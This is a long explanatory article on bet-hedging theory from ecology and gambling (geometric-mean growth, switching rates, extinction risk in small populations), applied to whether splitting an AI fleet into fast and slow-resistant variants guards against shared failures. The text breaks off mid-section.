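# Bet-hedging with small numbers: does splitting an AI fleet into fast-vulnerable and slow-resistant variants protect it from a shared failure?

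## What is bet-hedging, and what is a split fleet?

An operator of AI systems often runs many copies of a single model. The copies share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, so they also share the same flaws. A single fault, attack or unusual situation can therefore stop every copy at once. The operator might reduce this risk by moving some capacity to a second, slower version that withstands whatever stops the first. Biologists have studied a similar arrangement, called bet-hedging, in plants and bacteria since the 1960s, and have worked out mathematically when it is beneficial. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a split in AI systems, so it is unclear whether the biological results apply to them.

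A *fleet* is all the AI systems that one operator has deployed for a purpose, and a *copy* is one running instance of a model. A *variant* is a version of the system that differs from the others in its model, training or safeguards, and a fleet may run many copies of each variant. A *shared failure mode* is a cause that makes all copies of a variant fail at the same time.

Many robotaxis can fail at once. On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the streets of Wuhan, and some passengers were locked inside for up to 90 minutes. Spooky (2026), who relied on the city's traffic police for the account, reported in the Oddity Central article *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* that the cause was unknown. A shared flaw can also show up in one vehicle at a time. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly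 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis of the American company Waymo after several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

### Steadier success at a lower average

*Bet-hedging* means giving up some average success to make success vary less over time. This can be worthwhile because reproduction multiplies from one generation to the next. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) simulates a population whose members choose between a safe and a risky strategy. The safe strategy always has a payoff of 1.8, which one can think of as offspring per parent. The risky one has a payoff of 3.8 in good conditions and 0.2 in bad ones, and the two conditions are equally likely,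 so its average is 2.0.

Suppose every risky individual meets the same conditions, and one good season follows one bad one. The risky line shrinks, multiplying by 3.8 × 0.2 = 0.76, while the safe line multiplies by 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. The risky line has a higher ordinary (arithmetic) mean, 2.0 to 1.8, but a much lower geometric mean (for two seasons, the square root of the product), 0.87 to 1.8. According to Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, a strategy is bet-hedging if it raises the geometric mean fitness of a genotype (a line of individuals with the same genes) while lowering its arithmetic mean, as the safe strategy does here.

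The *long-term growth rate*, written Λ, expresses the same thing on a logarithmic scale. It is the average growth of the logarithm of population size per unit of time. Dávila-Romero, Cao-García and Dinis (2024), in *Extinction in agent-based and collective models of bet-hedging*, write it for a population that goes from n(0) to n(t) individuals as

Λ = (1/t) · ln[n(t)/n(0)], as t grows without limit.

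For the two lines above, Λ comes to about −0.14 per season for the risky one and 0.59 for the safe one.

A strategy counts as bet-hedging only if it lowers the average outcome. Haaland and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the term is "often misused and misunderstood", since writers apply it to any cautious behaviour or any variety among individuals. Caution that also raises the average is just the better strategy. Likewise, if the slower version in a fleet turned out to be as productive as the fast one in ordinary use, the operator could move everything to it and would have nothing to hedge.

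### Seeds and persisters

The classic case is an annual plant, which lives for one year. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, modelled an annual whose seeds either germinate and yield more seeds, in numbers that depend on the weather, or lie dormant in the soil, where some decay. He derived the germinating fraction that maximizes long-term growth. Rees (1994) explains the result with a simple version in which reproduction either succeeds or fails completely each year. If all the seeds germinate, average growth is highest, but the population dies out in the first failed year. It also dies out if no seeds ever germinate, because dormant seeds gradually perish. The best fraction is in between, and it is roughly the probability of a good year if each plant makes very many seeds.

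Bacteria are the other standard example. A strong antibiotic kills most of a population of genetically identical cells quickly, but a few survive. Bigger, who studied these survivors in the 1940s, named them *persisters*. Balaban, Merrin and colleagues followed single cells under the microscope in *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch* (2004) and found that persisters had been growing more slowly than their neighbours before the drug arrived. A persister's descendants are as easy to kill as the original population, so the survivors have not acquired a new gene and differ only in phenotype, the traits a cell shows.

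Dávila-Romero, Cao-García and Dinis reduce such cases to two types, which are the model for the split fleet. The *fast variant* (fast-vulnerable) grows or produces more in good conditions but is lost in bad ones. The *slow variant* (slow-resistant) grows or produces less in good conditions but survives bad ones. A split fleet runs both side by side.

To a microbiologist, a resistant cell can keep multiplying in the presence of the drug. Persisters stop multiplying and die more slowly than other cells, so *Definitions and guidelines for research on antibiotic persistence* (Balaban, Helaine and colleagues, 2019) classes them as "tolerant". The slow type in the two-type model also shrinks in the bad environment, but at a tenth of the fast type's rate. For AI systems, too, "slow-resistant" should mean only that the variant is much more likely to survive the shared failure, and it may do little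 useful work while the failure lasts.

The review *Beyond Resistance* (2026) contrasts bet-hedging with plasticity. In plasticity, cells change after detecting a signal, whereas a bet-hedging population diversifies beforehand, without a cue. Persisters fit this best when they arise spontaneously, at a constant rate, in a growing culture, but in most described cases a stress such as starvation produces them. An operator who waits for an alarm before switching to a safe mode is relying on plasticity, which works only if the alarm sounds in time. A split fleet is already running its slow copies when the trouble starts.

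### Everyone plays safe, or only some do

In *conservative* bet-hedging, every individual follows a low-risk strategy. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, give the example of a habitat with a long dry season and a short wet one. An animal built for the dry season would do best on average but might do terribly in the wet season. A generalist that copes with both does less well on average, but its results vary less between seasons. In *diversified* bet-hedging, individuals differ, so they are never all in the same state when a bad season comes. Dormant seeds and persisters are examples of this second kind.

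A population can in principle mix conservative and diversified bet-hedging, and some theorists treat them as the ends of a continuum. They are different projects for an operator, who would hedge conservatively by adding the same slow, careful checks to every copy, or diversify by splitting the fleet. Theory gives some reason to prefer the split. In the models with two distinct environments that the 2018 paper by Haaland and colleagues reviews, a conservative generalist never beats a population that produces specialists for each environment in proportion to how often it occurs. But those models assume that a specialist for the bad environment exists, and the operator of a fleet would first have to build one.

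### Bad luck that strikes everyone, and bad luck that strikes one at a time

*Environmental noise* is random change in conditions that affects all individuals at once, such as a drought. *Demographic noise* is chance variation in individual births and deaths. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (2025) compares it to independent coin flips that decide whether each individual survives, grows or reproduces.

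Only demographic noise fades as numbers grow. Suppose each individual survives a season with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. Of 10 individuals, 9 survive on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.95, or roughly a tenth of the survivors. Of 10,000 individuals, 9,000 survive on average, with a standard deviation of 30, or a third of one per cent. Even for the group of 10, the chance that everyone dies is one in ten billion. Now suppose the same 10 per cent risk comes from a drought that kills either everyone or no one. Average survival is still 90 per cent, but the chance of losing everyone is one in ten, whether there are 10 individuals or 10,000. *The dominant–egalitarian transition in species-rich communities* (2025) gives the general rule that demographic fluctuations grow with the square root of population size, while environmental fluctuations grow in proportion to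 it.

Bet-hedging of this kind, including the safe strategy in the earlier example, is worth its lower average when bad seasons hit all individuals together. Haaland and colleagues use the term "environmental grain" for the extent to which conditions affect all individuals in the same way. If each risky individual instead drew its own good or bad conditions, a large risky population would get close to its average of 2.0 every season and would outgrow the safe one at 1.8.

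### Extinction and total loss

*Extinction* is the loss of every individual. Mathematicians call it an absorbing state because a living population cannot return from it. A line with a high Λ can still go extinct when its numbers are low, so growth rates are an incomplete guide to its survival. For this reason, Dávila-Romero and colleagues simulate each individual separately. They find that simpler equations for the whole population match the simulation once there are about 100 individuals or more.

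The two kinds of noise also lead to very different times to extinction. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reviews how the average time to extinction depends on carrying capacity, the number of individuals the environment can support. With demographic noise alone, the time grows exponentially with carrying capacity, so large populations practically never die out on ecological timescales. Under strong environmental noise, it grows only as a power of carrying capacity, though this is well established only for populations already close to the threshold of decline. If the bad spells last long enough, extra capacity no longer delays extinction.

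A population can also die out before its hedge helps. Libby and Ratcliff (2019), in *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*, point out that bet-hedging puts hedgers at an immediate disadvantage and benefits them only later, and that competition and demographic noise can eliminate them in the meantime.

For a fleet, the equivalent of extinction is *total loss*, when every copy fails at once. It counts as total loss even if the operator can restart the copies, which is often possible. On 3 September 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models slowed sharply at 15:23 Slovenian time, and the company had a fix in place at 18:16, according to Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026).

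### The proposed translation

The table matches the parts of a living population with the parts of a fleet. Each match is a proposal, and the last column lists what would have to be true for it to hold.

| Living population | AI fleet | Proposal still to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Copy | Copies work or fail as separate units, except when a shared cause hits them |
| Phenotype | Variant | Variants differ in what makes them fail, as well as in speed |
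| Bad season | Shared failure | One cause stops all copies of the fast variant and spares most of the slow ones |
| Growth | Output or deployment | Gains and losses build on one another over time, as births and deaths do |
| Extinction | Total loss | Losing every copy does lasting harm, even if a restart is possible |

For an AI fleet, "small numbers" can mean few copies or few variants. When there are few copies, ordinary breakdowns matter, and they matter more after a split. For example, if an operator makes one of five copies slow, a single unrelated fault in that copy can remove the hedge.

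A fleet can also have thousands of copies of a single variant. Demographic noise then matters little, but a shared failure can still disable every copy at once. Libby and Ratcliff simulate a biological parallel, in which a population is kept at 1,000 organisms of two types and each time step has a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that removes one type completely. The two types grow equally well, so they differ only in their vulnerabilities, unlike a fast and a slow variant. If all the organisms are of the type that the disaster strikes, the population dies out despite its size.

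The benefit of a second variant depends on the *conditional failure probability*, c, which is the chance that the slow variant fails when the fast variant has failed. If a shared failure stops the fast variant with probability 0.1 in some period, the operator loses the whole fleet with probability 0.1 × c. Splitting the fleet leaves this risk at 10 per cent if c = 1, but cuts it to 1 per cent if c = 0.1. Using a different supplier does not by itself make c small. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) notes that on the afternoon when Claude faltered, users also reported trouble with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Each of these four products comes from a different company.

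## Why can a mixed population outgrow a uniform one?

A mixture of two types can outgrow either type alone because growth compounds from one period to the next. Suppose that each period is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2, regardless of earlier periods, and that every individual faces the same conditions. The fast type multiplies by 4 in a good period and dies out in a bad one. The slow type stays the same size in both. On average, the fast type multiplies by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 per period, compared with 1 for the slow type.

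An all-fast population is still certain to die out, because a bad period comes sooner or later. Its chance of lasting ten periods is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If it does last, it grows by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The average over all possible histories is 3.2¹⁰, or about 113,000, but almost nine in ten populations are extinct by then, and the rest are about nine times larger than the average.

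Now let a share f of the population be fast at the start of each period. In a good period the population multiplies by 4f + (1 − f) = 1 + 3f. In a bad period only the slow members survive, so it multiplies by 1 − f. Over a long run about 80 per cent of periods are good, which makes the long-term growth rate

Λ(f) = 0.8 ln(1 + 3f) + 0.2 ln(1 − f).

This is the logarithm of the geometric mean. It peaks where the benefit of a slightly larger fast share in good periods equals the harm in bad ones, which happens when 2.4/(1 + 3f) = 0.2/(1 − f), or f = 0.733. With that share, the population multiplies by 3.2 in a good period and by 0.267 in a bad one, and its long-run growth factor is about 1.95 per period. Over ten periods that include two bad ones, in any order, it grows about 780-fold.

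Neither type can sustain growth alone, because the fast type dies out in a bad period and the slow type never grows. The mixture works only if the population restores its split every period, which requires some individuals or their offspring to change type. After a good period 92 per cent of the population is fast, and after a bad one none of it is. If the types were fixed, the first bad period would remove the fast type for good, and growth would stop.

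The same mathematics comes up in gambling. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) traces most models of bet-hedging back to Kelly, who studied a gambler betting on a long series of horse races in 1956. A gambler who maximizes expected wealth puts everything on one horse and is ruined the first time it loses. Kelly proposed maximizing the growth rate of wealth instead. Gamblers who bet all their money on every race do this by dividing it among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning, whatever odds the bookmaker offers.

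In the example above, Kelly's rule would make 80 per cent of the population fast. The best share is slightly lower because the slow type maintains its numbers in good periods, whereas a losing bet returns nothing. The difference shrinks as the fast type becomes more productive. If the fast type multiplied by 100 in good periods, the best share would be 79.8 per cent.

Given enough time, a Kelly gambler ends up ahead of anyone who follows an essentially different strategy, and the ratio between their fortunes grows without limit. But this can take a long time. When Tal and Tran compared a Kelly strategy with a more cautious one, the lead was still switching between the two strategies after about 500 generations.

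### Hedging pays when failures are correlated

Suppose each fast individual has a 20 per cent risk of dying, independently of the others. Of a million fast individuals, about 800,000 survive each period and multiply by 4, so the population grows 3.2-fold per period. The mixture with 73.3 per cent fast members grows only 0.733 × 3.2 + 0.267 × 1 = 2.61-fold. The slow members now only reduce growth, so in a large population the benefit of hedging comes from the correlation between failures.

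Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, express this with an approximate formula for the geometric mean G of a genotype:

G ≈ μ − ρσ²/(2μ).

In this formula, μ is an individual's average success, σ² is its variance, and ρ is the correlation between the success of two individuals of the same genotype in the same year. If all of them do well or badly together, ρ is 1. If they succeed or fail independently and the population is large, ρ is close to 0 and variance barely lowers the genotype's geometric mean. The formula works only when the variation is small compared with the average. For the all-fast population that a bad period wipes out, it gives 2.8, but the true geometric mean is zero.

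In a milder example of the formula, Starrfelt and Kokko compare four genotypes of an annual plant where dry and wet years are equally likely and all plants have the same weather. The numbers are relative, so a value below 1 does not mean the population is shrinking.

| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1.000 | 0.580 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
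| Wet-year specialist | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixture with 44% dry-year specialists | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The wet-year specialist has the highest ordinary mean, but both hedging genotypes outgrow it. The generalist, a conservative hedger, reduces the variance σ² to zero because each plant does equally well in any year. In the mixture, a diversified hedger, individual plants have a slightly higher variance than the wet-year specialist's, 0.042 against 0.040. But the correlation between plants, ρ, falls from 1 to about 0.01 because some plants do well when others do badly.

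Most real cases lie between complete correlation and independence. Starrfelt and Kokko also consider years in which three quarters of the plants get one kind of weather and the rest get the other. This lowers ρ for a specialist to 1/4. The wet-year specialist's geometric mean rises to 0.794, so it now beats the generalist. The best mixture has 30 per cent dry-year specialists instead of 44. By the same reasoning, an operator gains from a slow variant only to the extent that the fast copies fail together.

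The advice not to put all one's eggs in one basket can therefore mislead. Starrfelt and Kokko describe a mother who lays two eggs, where each nest has a 50 per cent chance of flooding. If she uses one nest, she ends up with either no young or two. If she uses two, she often ends up with one, but the average is one in both cases. When floods hit nests independently, a large population contains so many nests that the good and bad luck cancel out, and splitting the eggs brings little benefit. If building a second nest even slightly reduced the average number of surviving young, natural selection would remove the habit of splitting them.

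Hedging against independent risks can still spread, however large the population is, when individuals compete only with a few neighbours. Overton and Sharkey model a population as a network in which the neighbours of a dead individual compete to fill its place. Each replacement depends on only those few neighbours, so luck does not average out among them.

### How often should individuals switch?

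Many organisms maintain a mixed population by switching type at random. Kussell and Leibler (2005) worked out how often they should switch, and Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste (2022) restate the rule for two types and two environments in *Pareto-optimal trade-off for phenotypic switching of populations in a stochastic environment*. Individuals should leave a type at the same rate as the environment that suits it ends. If good spells last 100 hours on average and bad spells 20, each fast cell should have a 1 per cent chance per hour of turning slow, and each slow cell a 5 per cent chance per hour of turning back.

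The rule balances two costs. In a good spell, every fast cell that turns slow reduces growth, and this cost is proportional to the switching rate π₁. But if too few cells switch, the slow type is a tiny minority when the bad spell starts, and the population keeps shrinking until that minority takes over. The delay grows with the logarithm of 1/π₁. Let Q₁ be the fraction of time that is good and κ the number of good–bad cycles per unit of time. The part of the long-term growth rate that depends on π₁ is then

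−Q₁π₁ + κ ln π₁,

which is highest at π₁ = κ/Q₁. This is one divided by the average length of a good spell, as the rule requires.

The best switching rate does not depend on the types' growth rates, just as the best bet in Kelly's analysis does not depend on the odds. Mistakes in the switching rate do fairly little harm, and a rate that is too low does less harm than one that is too high by the same factor. Under the same approximation, a population that switches out of one type at twice the best rate ends each good–bad cycle about 26 per cent smaller than it would have at the best rate, compared with about 18 per cent smaller if it switches at half the best rate.

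Kussell and Leibler also compared random switching with plasticity, which requires sensors. Cells must maintain these sensors all the time but benefit from them only when conditions change, so random switching does better when changes are rare.

Their rule for the best switching rates assumes a large population and spells long enough for the better type to take over before conditions change again. Dinis and colleagues tested it in simulations where the fast type grows at a rate of 2 in good spells and shrinks at the same rate in bad ones, while the slow type grows and shrinks at 0.2. When good spells lasted 100 or 10 time units on average and bad spells about a third as long, the best switching rates were close to the rule's predictions. When good spells averaged 1 unit and bad ones 0.3, a uniform population did best.

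Between these extremes a mixture still helps, but it needs less switching. When both kinds of spell lasted 1 time unit on average, the best switching rates were about 0.26 and 0.25, roughly a quarter of what the rule gives. In a more general analysis, *Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (2017), Hufton, Lin and Galla likewise found that the best rates fall well below the environment's own switching rates when it changes at intermediate speed. They also found that mixtures are useful over a wider range of speeds when the environment changes at random than on a fixed schedule.

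Yang, Kocher and Dill (2025), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments*, split a population's long-term growth into two parts. The first is the growth it would have if its mix of types were unrelated to current conditions. The second comes from tracking, which means having more of the right type at the right time. A population can track its environment even if no individual senses anything, because the better type multiplies faster and its share rises. This takes time, so tracking contributes almost nothing when conditions change very quickly. It also contributes little when conditions hardly ever change, since one type is then right nearly all the time.

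### Giving up a little growth for steadier growth

Two populations with the same long-term growth rate can have very different histories along the way. Dinis and colleagues therefore measured how much growth varies over a finite time, as well as its average. They looked for the switching rates that give the least variation for each level of growth. Economists call such a set a *Pareto front*, where improving one quantity means giving up some of the other.

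When both kinds of spell last 1 time unit, the switching rates that maximize growth give Λ = 0.239, with a standard deviation of 1.13. The standard deviation of the measured growth rate shrinks with the square root of the observation time, so over 25 time units it is about 0.23, nearly as large as the average. If the results are roughly normally distributed, about one in seven populations using these growth-maximizing rates would be smaller after 25 time units than at the start.

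A slightly different pair of switching rates gives Λ = 0.235 and a standard deviation of 1.07, which reduces the growth rate by less than 2 per cent and the variance by about 10 per cent. Further along the front, the same reduction in variance requires a larger loss of growth. At Λ = 0.21, the population has lost 12 per cent of its growth rate for a 35 per cent fall in variance. With almost the whole population in the slow type, the standard deviation is only 0.20, but growth is practically zero.

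A small move from maximum growth toward safety reduces growth very little, because the slope of any smooth curve is zero at its top. The variance is not at its own minimum there, so it starts to fall immediately. The same should therefore hold in many other models. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) shows the same shape for Kelly's gambler betting on two horses. On one side of the point of maximum growth, the gambler trades growth for safety. On the other side, a riskier bet brings more variation and less growth, so nobody has a reason to choose it.

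In the example with 73.3 per cent fast members, lowering that share to 65 per cent reduces growth from 1.95 to 1.93 per period and cuts the standard deviation of logarithmic growth by 14 per cent. Raising the share to 80 per cent also reduces growth to 1.93, but increases the standard deviation by 14 per cent. Someone unsure of the best share should therefore err towards slightly too many slow members. Tal and Tran note that gamblers face the same problem because they have to estimate the odds from past data. This often leads them to bet too much, and many deliberately bet less than Kelly's formula recommends.

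A population that can always recover from a bad run loses little by maximizing growth, but one that might die out has reason to give up some growth for steadiness.

### Evidence from living populations

Several experiments have looked for these mechanisms in living organisms. In their 2004 study of persisters, Balaban, Merrin and colleagues worked mostly with mutants of the bacterium *E. coli*, especially hipA7, in which persisters are more than a thousand times as common as in the normal strain. They grew hipA7 cells in narrow grooves, where each cell's descendants formed a line, and filmed the lines getting longer. They then added the antibiotic ampicillin for five hours, washed it out, and looked for cells that started dividing again. They traced these survivors back through the film and saw that the cells had not been growing before the ampicillin was added.

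Measurements of bacteria show both the benefit and the cost of growing slowly. Ampicillin killed ordinary hipA7 cells with a characteristic time of 25 minutes, compared with 6 hours for persisters. But when starved cells received fresh food, most started growing after about 40 minutes, while the persisters took about 14 hours. In another mutant, hipQ, the persisters kept dividing, but roughly ten times more slowly than the other cells.

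This is good evidence that the two types exist before the shock and that slow growth is associated with survival. It is weaker evidence of random switching, because the hipA7 persisters formed when the culture ran out of food. The experiment also could not show why persisters evolved, though Balaban and colleagues suggested that selection had "possibly" favoured them because they help a population survive changing conditions.

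Yeast has a similar arrangement, though without two separate types. In *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* (2012), Levy, Ziv and Siegal studied genetically identical cells in comfortable conditions. They followed tens of thousands of tiny colonies at once, recording how fast each one grew, how much of a chosen protein it made and whether it survived stress (Meadows, *Yeast Survive by Hedging Their Bets*, 2012). Growth rates varied widely and continuously. Slow-growing cells tended to contain more Tsl1, a protein that helps regulate production of the protective sugar trehalose. Both slow growth and high Tsl1 predicted which cells would survive heat.

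The differences disappeared within a few generations, so they were not inherited mutations. Cells with a lot of Tsl1 also tended to be older, so their slow growth and toughness might be a by-product of ageing that happens to help cells survive heat. Levy and colleagues wrote only that the pattern "might be an adaptation" to unpredictable conditions. The follow-up study *Control of nongenetic heterogeneity in growth rate and stress tolerance* (2018) still called it a "putative" case of bet-hedging.

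Acar, Mettetal and van Oudenaarden tested the link between switching and the environment more directly in 2008. They engineered yeast cells that switched at random between two states, each of which grew better in one of two environments, and compared a fast-switching population with a slow-switching one. The fast switchers grew more when the environment changed often, and the slow switchers when it changed rarely, as Kussell and Leibler's rule predicts. Because the researchers built the switch, the result shows that matching the switching rate to the environment raises growth, but not whether wild yeast has evolved to do this.

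Bet-hedging can also evolve in laboratory populations that start without it. In 2009 Beaumont and colleagues reported an experiment that kept 12 populations of bacteria under conditions that repeatedly favoured new forms. At first the populations adapted through new mutations. A genotype that switched rapidly between forms by itself then appeared and persisted, but only in two of the 12. In one of these two, the last of nine mutations was enough to cause the switching, but it was an advantage only because of earlier mutations. The experimental conditions were also unusually favourable to switching.

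Outside the laboratory, the best-studied case is seed dormancy in desert annuals. In 2007, Venable compared species in the Sonoran Desert using about two decades of records. The species whose reproductive success varied most from year to year also left the largest share of their seeds dormant, as the theory predicts. This comparison cannot rule out some other difference between the species that affects both. However, Tal and Tran cite later work by Gremer and Venable in which delayed germination in desert annuals met proposed criteria for adaptive bet-hedging.

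Simons's 2011 review found plausible examples of bet-hedging in more than 100 studies, covering 16 phyla (the broadest groups of organisms). Most of the evidence was of the weaker kinds, and few studies had directly measured whether the supposed hedge was an advantage in nature. Variation among individuals is, by itself, weak evidence of bet-hedging. Tal and Tran point out that it can also come from genetic differences or unequal cell division, neither of which requires a history of unpredictable conditions. To show that a trait is a hedge, a researcher has to measure how much it reduces survival or reproduction in ordinary years and how much it helps in bad ones, over a period long enough to include some bad years.

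Much of this uncertainty is about whether natural selection produced the mixtures. That matters less to the operator of an AI fleet, who would design the split. The engineered yeast is the closest precedent, since Acar and colleagues also built their two types and chose how often the cells would switch type. They could rely on each type doing better in one of the environments because they had designed it to.

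## How much does a split lower extinction risk when numbers are small?

A split can turn near-certain extinction into a good chance of survival, even for a population of ten. Dávila-Romero and colleagues simulated populations of ten with a fast and a slow type. With the split that maximizes growth, 37 per cent died out, and with the safest split, 28 per cent did. A rough calculation for the same conditions puts the extinction risk at about 97 per cent for ten fast individuals that never change type. Starting with more individuals also lowers the risk. The extra numbers help less when a bad spell kills faster, and they do not help at all if it kills everyone at once, which is the case closest to a shared failure in an AI fleet.

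### Ten individuals and two environments

The model alternates between a good and a bad environment, each lasting a random time that averages 1 unit. Fast individuals reproduce at a rate of 2 in the good environment and die at a rate of 2 in the bad one. For slow individuals, both rates are 0.2. Nobody dies in the good environment or reproduces in the bad one. Individuals change type at random, without sensing the environment. The two switching rates, from fast to slow and from slow to fast, make up the population's strategy.

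Dinis and colleagues used the same numbers, but their equations treat the population as a continuous quantity that can become tiny without reaching zero. In the newer model, the population consists of whole individuals, so it can die out.

The simulations start with 10 individuals, half of them fast, or with 40, and run until time 1000. In each small time step, the program draws at random whether the environment changes, how many individuals of each type reproduce or die, and how many switch. With 10,000 runs for each strategy, the chance error in the extinction risks is at most about half a percentage point. In the table, Λ is the long-term growth rate, and D measures how widely the logarithm of population size spreads around its average path, with a variance of about 2Dt after a long time t. Λ and D come from the continuous equations, and the risks come from the simulations.

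| Strategy | Λ | D | Risk of extinction from 10 starters | Risk of extinction from 40 starters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest growth | 0.239 | 0.638 | 36.7% | 18.5% |
| Compromise | 0.210 | 0.414 | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Safest | 0.161 | 0.270 | 27.7% | 9.1% |
| Steadiest | 0.00007 | 0.020 | 85.4% | 70.6% |

The safest strategy keeps individuals slow for much longer than the fastest-growth strategy does. Under the safest strategy, a fast individual turns slow after 1.4 time units on average, and a slow one turns back after 10. Under the fastest-growth strategy, both switch after about 4. The safest strategy has a third less growth and less than half the spread. It lowers the risk of extinction by 24 per cent when the population starts with 10 individuals and by 51 per cent when it starts with 40, a reduction of about 9 percentage points in both cases.

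Most of this protection is possible with a smaller loss of growth. The compromise strategy, the safest on the Pareto front, gives up 12 per cent of the growth rate and achieves almost four fifths of the reduction in risk.

The steadiest strategy has by far the highest extinction risk. It makes almost the whole population slow, and the slow type loses as much in bad spells as it gains in good ones. The population therefore stays small, and its low variance does not save it from eventually dying out in a run of deaths. Under the other strategies, most extinctions happen early, while the population is still small. With the compromise strategy, the risk has almost disappeared by time 50, when a population on the average path has grown from ten individuals to several hundred thousand.

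These risks are probably underestimates. In reality some individuals die in good conditions and some reproduce in bad ones, and Dávila-Romero and colleagues note that including both would make population size fluctuate more.

### The risk is a power of the starting number

Extinction risk depends on growth, variance and population size. To approximate how they combine, we can treat x, the natural logarithm of the population size, as a random walk that drifts upward at a steady rate of Λ per time unit and has variance 2Dt after time t. We count the population as extinct when x reaches 0, which corresponds to one individual, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and the walk would never get there.

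Let P(x) be the probability that a walk starting at x ever reaches 0. To fall by a + b, the walk has to fall by a and then by b. Its later steps don't depend on its earlier ones, so the probabilities multiply, giving P(a + b) = P(a) × P(b). An exponential function has this property, so P(x) = e^(−θx) for some number θ.

To find θ, consider what happens to the average of e^(−θx) during a short time dt. The upward drift lowers it by a fraction θΛdt, and the spread raises it by a fraction θ²Ddt. The average chance of eventual extinction cannot change just because time passes, so the two effects must cancel. This gives θ = Λ/D. A population of n₀ individuals starts at x = ln n₀, and its long-run probability of extinction is therefore

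n₀^(−Λ/D).

Extinction risk falls as a power of the number of starters, and the strategy sets the exponent, Λ/D, which is about 0.37 for the fastest-growth strategy and 0.60 for the safest one. Each doubling of the starting number therefore multiplies the risk by 0.77 under the first strategy and by 0.66 under the second. Because the safest strategy's advantage grows with each doubling, it cut the simulated risk, relative to the fastest-growth strategy, by only a quarter from 10 starters but by half from 40.

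According to the formula, the advantage in percentage points is greatest at about eight starters and then shrinks, because a large population is fairly safe under either strategy. This fits a suggestion by Dávila-Romero and colleagues for laboratory evolution experiments, in which researchers repeatedly move a sample of microbes to fresh food. The suggestion is to transfer very few cells if the goal is to see safer strategies evolve, because the microbes' strategy hardly affects whether a large sample survives.

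The formula also covers a population without a split. Each type shrinks in bad spells as fast as it grows in good ones, and the two environments are equally common, so a population of one type has Λ = 0 and a long-run extinction risk of n₀⁰ = 1, whatever its starting size. For an all-fast population, D is 2, and the same random walk gives an extinction risk by time 1000 of about 97 per cent from 10 individuals and 95 per cent from 40. Introducing a split lowers the risk by more than half, which is far more than quadrupling the starting numbers does. This case favours splitting because neither type can grow by itself.

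The approximation is only moderately accurate. For the fastest-growth strategy, it gives extinction risks of 42 per cent from 10 starters and 25 per cent from 40, compared with 37 and 18.5 per cent in the simulations. For the safest strategy, it gives 25 and 11 per cent, compared with 28 and 9 per cent. It therefore exaggerates how much the safest strategy helps 10 starters, giving a 41 per cent reduction in risk instead of 24 per cent. Ovaskainen and Meerson warn that approximations of this kind describe ordinary fluctuations well but extrapolate from them to the rare, large ones that cause extinction.

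### More individuals or a safer strategy?

Dávila-Romero and colleagues state in the abstract of the version published in 2026 that quadrupling the numbers has a greater effect than switching from the fastest-growth to the safest strategy. Their simulations support this for a starting population of ten. Forty individuals with the fastest-growth strategy die out 18.5 per cent of the time, while ten with the safest strategy die out 27.7 per cent of the time.

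A much smaller increase would be enough to match the safest strategy. If extinction risk falls as a power of the starting number between 10 and 40, about 18 individuals with the fastest-growth strategy are as safe as 10 with the safest one.

The factor of four comes from putting the 2024 preprint's exponents, 0.37 and 0.61, into the formula. A population of N with the first exponent is as safe as a population of 10 with the second if N^(−0.37) = 10^(−0.61). N must then be larger than 10 by a factor of 10^((0.61 − 0.37)/0.37), or roughly 4. The preprint repeats the calculation with exponents from the simulations, 0.68 and 0.80, and gets a factor of 1.4.

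The preprint is not fully consistent on this point. The simulated values of Λ and D in its table for ten starters give exponents of about 0.50 and 0.59, not 0.68 and 0.80. This makes little difference to the result, because the necessary increase depends on the ratio between the exponents and is about 1.5 with either pair. The preprint also describes the 40 starters in one place as 10 of each type, which would make only 20, but the simulated risks fit the formula much better with 40.

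A larger problem for the headline claim is that the factor grows with the starting population. Starting from 40 individuals, matching the safest strategy takes about nine times as many by the formula, or just over four times as many if the trend in the simulated risks continues. A population of ten can get the same protection from a few more individuals as from a safer strategy, but the claim probably stops being true at about 40 starters.

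### How fast a bad spell kills

A larger population is more likely to survive a bad spell because it takes longer for everyone to die. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) uses this to derive another power law. In its model, each newborn is fast or slow at random and stays that way for life. The population cannot exceed its starting number, which is 100 in most of the simulations. Because it can never grow large enough to be safe, it is certain to die out eventually, and a strategy can only change how long that takes.

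Suppose a bad spell begins when there are N individuals, and they die at a rate λ. After a time t, about N × e^(−λt) of them are left. This number falls to one when t = ln(N)/λ, so the spell has to last about that long to wipe out the population. If bad spells end at random after 1 time unit on average, the chance that a spell lasts at least T is e^(−T). The chance that a given spell lasts long enough is therefore

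e^(−ln(N)/λ) = N^(−1/λ).

It takes 2^λ times as many individuals to halve this risk. The required increase is modest when deaths are slow, but quickly becomes impossible as they speed up:

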